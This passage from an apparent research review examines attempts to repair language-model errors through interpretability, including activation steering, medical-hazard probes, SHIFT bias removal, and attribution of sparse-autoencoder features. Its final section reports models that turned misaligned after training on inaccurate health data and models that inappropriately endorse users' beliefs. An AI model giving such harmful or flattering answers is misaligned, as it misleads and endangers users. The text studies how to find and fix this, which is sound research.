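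General disturbance can't explain these effects, because subtracting a random direction of the same size corrected one wrong sign in 4,215 tests and broke no correct sign in 5,100. But the study didn't compare the subtraction with a threshold shift. In Qwen, the subtraction changed some minus signs to plus, both wrong and correct ones, and changed no plus signs, as adding a constant toward plus would do. Such a shift alone can't explain the results in Llama and Mistral, where some plus signs turned into minus signs. With α = 3, an amplifier that had pushed toward plus pushes toward minus.

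The best result came from Qwen's integrals, where the subtraction corrected 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and broke none of 50 correct ones. Shifting the threshold could have worked equally well if the wrong signs had smaller leads than the correct ones.

Another experiment tested whether the high-scoring layers contain something specific to errors. The researchers replaced the output of Llama's layer 79 during determinant errors with its average output during correct solutions, which flipped 27 of 189 wrong signs. When they averaged only over correct solutions with the same written sign as the error, the replacement corrected just eight, so most of the original effect must have come from the mixture of plus and minus signs in the average. The researchers conclude that the direction they subtracted represents minus signs in general, whether right or wrong.

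All these counts are about a single sign in a replayed solution. When the models kept writing after a strong subtraction, they often didn't reach a readable final answer, so the study couldn't measure how many problems the repair would solve.

### Why did Phi-4 resist?

The researchers located the decision by applying the model's output weights to the residual stream after every layer and recording where the written sign had its largest lead. In Phi-4, this point fell in the last quarter of the network for 97% of the determinant errors with a clear final lead, and for all such errors on integrals. No other model's decisions were more consistently late. Yet the subtraction flipped only 6 of 173 wrong minus signs on determinants and 4 of 108 on integrals. The researchers had predicted this failure based on their first batch of problems.

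Phi-4 had much larger leads than the other models. Its median lead on determinant errors in the first batch was 17.8, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 for most of the others. The subtraction reduced Phi-4's leads proportionally, to about 58% of their original size on determinants. A lead of 17.8 would therefore fall to about 10 without changing sign. The only two errors that flipped in that batch had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

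The push toward the written sign also came from many layers. On determinants, fifteen MLP layers contributed to it, and the two that the researchers changed supplied only 19% of it. Removing the outputs of all fifteen lowered the average lead by just 1.34, possibly because of self-repair. On integrals, raising α to 12 in one layer flipped 29 of 40 errors, but the average push was then larger than any lead in the sample, so it would have flipped almost any answer.

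The paper concludes that knowing where a model makes a decision doesn't show how easily one can change it. This is true of the depth at which the lead peaks, but two other quantities gave good reason to expect the repair to fail. The layer scores had already shown that Phi-4's push was widely spread, and its output showed large leads.

### Missed hazards in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a model that overlooked medical hazards. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard, to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The model replied in free text, and a program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911". By this measure, the model detected 65 hazards and missed 79.

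The researchers also trained linear probes on the model's internal activations to separate hazards from benign cases. The best probe had an *AUROC* of 98.2%, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen benign case 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues compare this with the 45% of hazards the model detected and call the 53-percentage-point difference a gap between knowledge and action.

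However, the two percentages measure different things, because AUROC describes a ranking and doesn't depend on a threshold, while the detection rate depends on how readily the model recommends urgent action. The probe may also have detected something other than medical danger, such as who wrote the case. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that only detected whether a physician wrote the case would have an AUROC of about 83%.

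To steer the model, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and found 3,695 features whose activations were associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average values in correctly detected hazards. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and broke none of the 65 correct detections. Doubling the values made no difference, and changing random features had no effect either.

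Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But the steering might also have been too weak, or a programming error might have stopped it from reaching the model, and they report no check that would rule this out. They also chose the features by statistical association rather than by gradient scores, which predicted the effects of changing features much better in Guo and colleagues' tests. The failed steering is therefore evidence more about how hard errors are to repair than about gradient-based attribution.

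The most successful method used the difference between the model's average activations on detected and missed hazards. Adding this direction at layer 23 had the following effects:

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
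| Hazard direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

At strength 10, the model detected 15 more hazards overall. Basu and colleagues did not test a random direction at that strength, but at strength 5 the hazard direction did better than a random one. They calculated the hazard direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, so the gain might be smaller on new cases.

They don't report how the steering affected benign cases, which is a serious omission because a general push toward urgent advice would also cause more false alarms. The unsteered model correctly handled 216 benign cases. If steering had turned 15 of these (7%) into false alarms, it would have produced no net gain in accuracy. A hospital might still accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed emergencies, since a missed emergency can do more harm than an unnecessary call, but lowering the threshold for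 urgent advice might achieve the same result.

Some of the 79 misses were also errors by the program that read the replies. It recognized "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". An improved version counted 39 misses, so some of the apparent corrections may have been only changes in wording.

A test on another model, Steerling-8B, shows why the random comparison matters. This model passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, which a user can adjust. Suppressing concepts associated with hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards and undid 29 correct detections.

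### Removing a misleading signal from a classifier

Repair has worked much better when a classifier relies on a misleading signal but could use a better one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could succeed by recognizing gender.

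Here is a simple version of the problem. Suppose evidence about the profession adds 1 toward the right answer, while gender adds 2 toward nurse for a woman and 2 toward professor for a man:

| Person | Margin toward nurse | Answer | Margin without gender | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 + 2 = 3 | nurse, correct | 1 | nurse, correct |
| Male nurse | 1 − 2 = −1 | professor, wrong | 1 | nurse, correct |
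| Female professor | −1 + 2 = 1 | nurse, wrong | −1 | professor, correct |
| Male professor | −1 − 2 = −3 | professor, correct | −1 | professor, correct |

Removing the gender signal corrects both errors and introduces no new ones. No decision threshold could do this, because the female professor has a higher margin toward nurse than the male nurse does, so even the best threshold gets only three of the four cases right.

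The method that Marks and colleagues developed, called *SHIFT*, works as follows:

1. Use integrated gradients with a zero baseline to find the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's probability of the correct label on the training data.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
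3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier's final layer on the same one-sided data.

The scores therefore come from examples where gender and profession agree, not from a collection of errors. They show what the classifier's answers depend on in those examples, and a person decides which of those dependencies are legitimate. For a classifier built on Pythia-70M, the search found 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant. For one built on Gemma-2-2B, it found 46, and they judged 43 irrelevant.

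They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives overall accuracy, followed by accuracy on whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Version | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9%, 24.4% | 67.7%, 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8%, 24.4% | 67.3%, 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5%, 76.0% | 76.0%, 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1%, 89.0% | 95.0%, 92.9% |
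| Trained on balanced data | 93.0%, 91.9% | 95.0%, 93.1% |

Removing the features from the Pythia classifier raised overall accuracy by 26.6 percentage points, so it corrected many more answers than it broke. The Gemma classifier lost some useful information along with gender, but retraining restored it without bringing the bias back. Removing random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered.

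Removing neurons worked less well, even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the neurons that contributed most to recognizing gender. Accuracy reached 75.5% with Pythia and fell slightly with Gemma, because those neurons also helped to recognize professions. The repair depended on components that separated gender from profession.

Critics have since objected that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. Gender appears in the biographies mostly through words such as "she" and "Mr", so a method that only detects individual words can remove it. Removing ten features immediately after Pythia's embedding layer, before the model combines information from different words, gave 85.6% accuracy, nearly as high as removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier gave 93.7%, without an autoencoder or attribution scores.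 That classifier read an earlier layer of Pythia than the original classifier did, and the same deletion gave 86.5% at the original layer.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should make more comparisons like the one with word deletion. They think an intervention based on a model's internals should do better than simpler methods, such as prompting or fine-tuning, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. The comparison with word deletion doesn't test one advantage of SHIFT, which is that someone using it can discover that gender is the problem by inspecting the features, whereas deleting gendered words requires knowing this beforehand. This advantage would be more useful for a misleading signal that no short list of words could capture.

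### Features behind misaligned answers

Gradient scores have also helped OpenAI researchers find features that change a model's behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that began giving harmful answers on other subjects after it was trained on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt.

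For each answer, they scored a feature at every token of the prompt with

score = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here, a is the model's activation vector at that token, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction and g is the gradient of the answer's loss. A positive score means replacing the feature's value with its average should make the answer less likely. The formula is attribution patching with an average baseline.

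They then subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The result is a score for the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, the whole-answer equivalent of a yes-or-no margin.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing changed, one at a time, the 100 features with the largest differences in attribution. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and strengthened it in a separate, aligned model, and GPT-5 graded the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They found the same pattern in another model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately.

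The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both experiments. It responded to emotionally charged political writing. Strengthening it made answers aggressive and extreme, increasing misalignment by 53% in one experiment and inappropriate endorsement by 40% in the other. These were the largest increases from any feature tested.

This is fairly direct evidence that gradient scores can find better features to change than activation differences. The comparison is imperfect because the attribution scores came from pairs of answers by one model, while the activation differences came from two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report average changes in behaviour, not how many bad answers became good or how many good answers became worse. Suppressing the provocative feature could make a harmful answer acceptable, but it might also weaken an answer that was right to be forceful, such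 as a warning not to mix two medicines.
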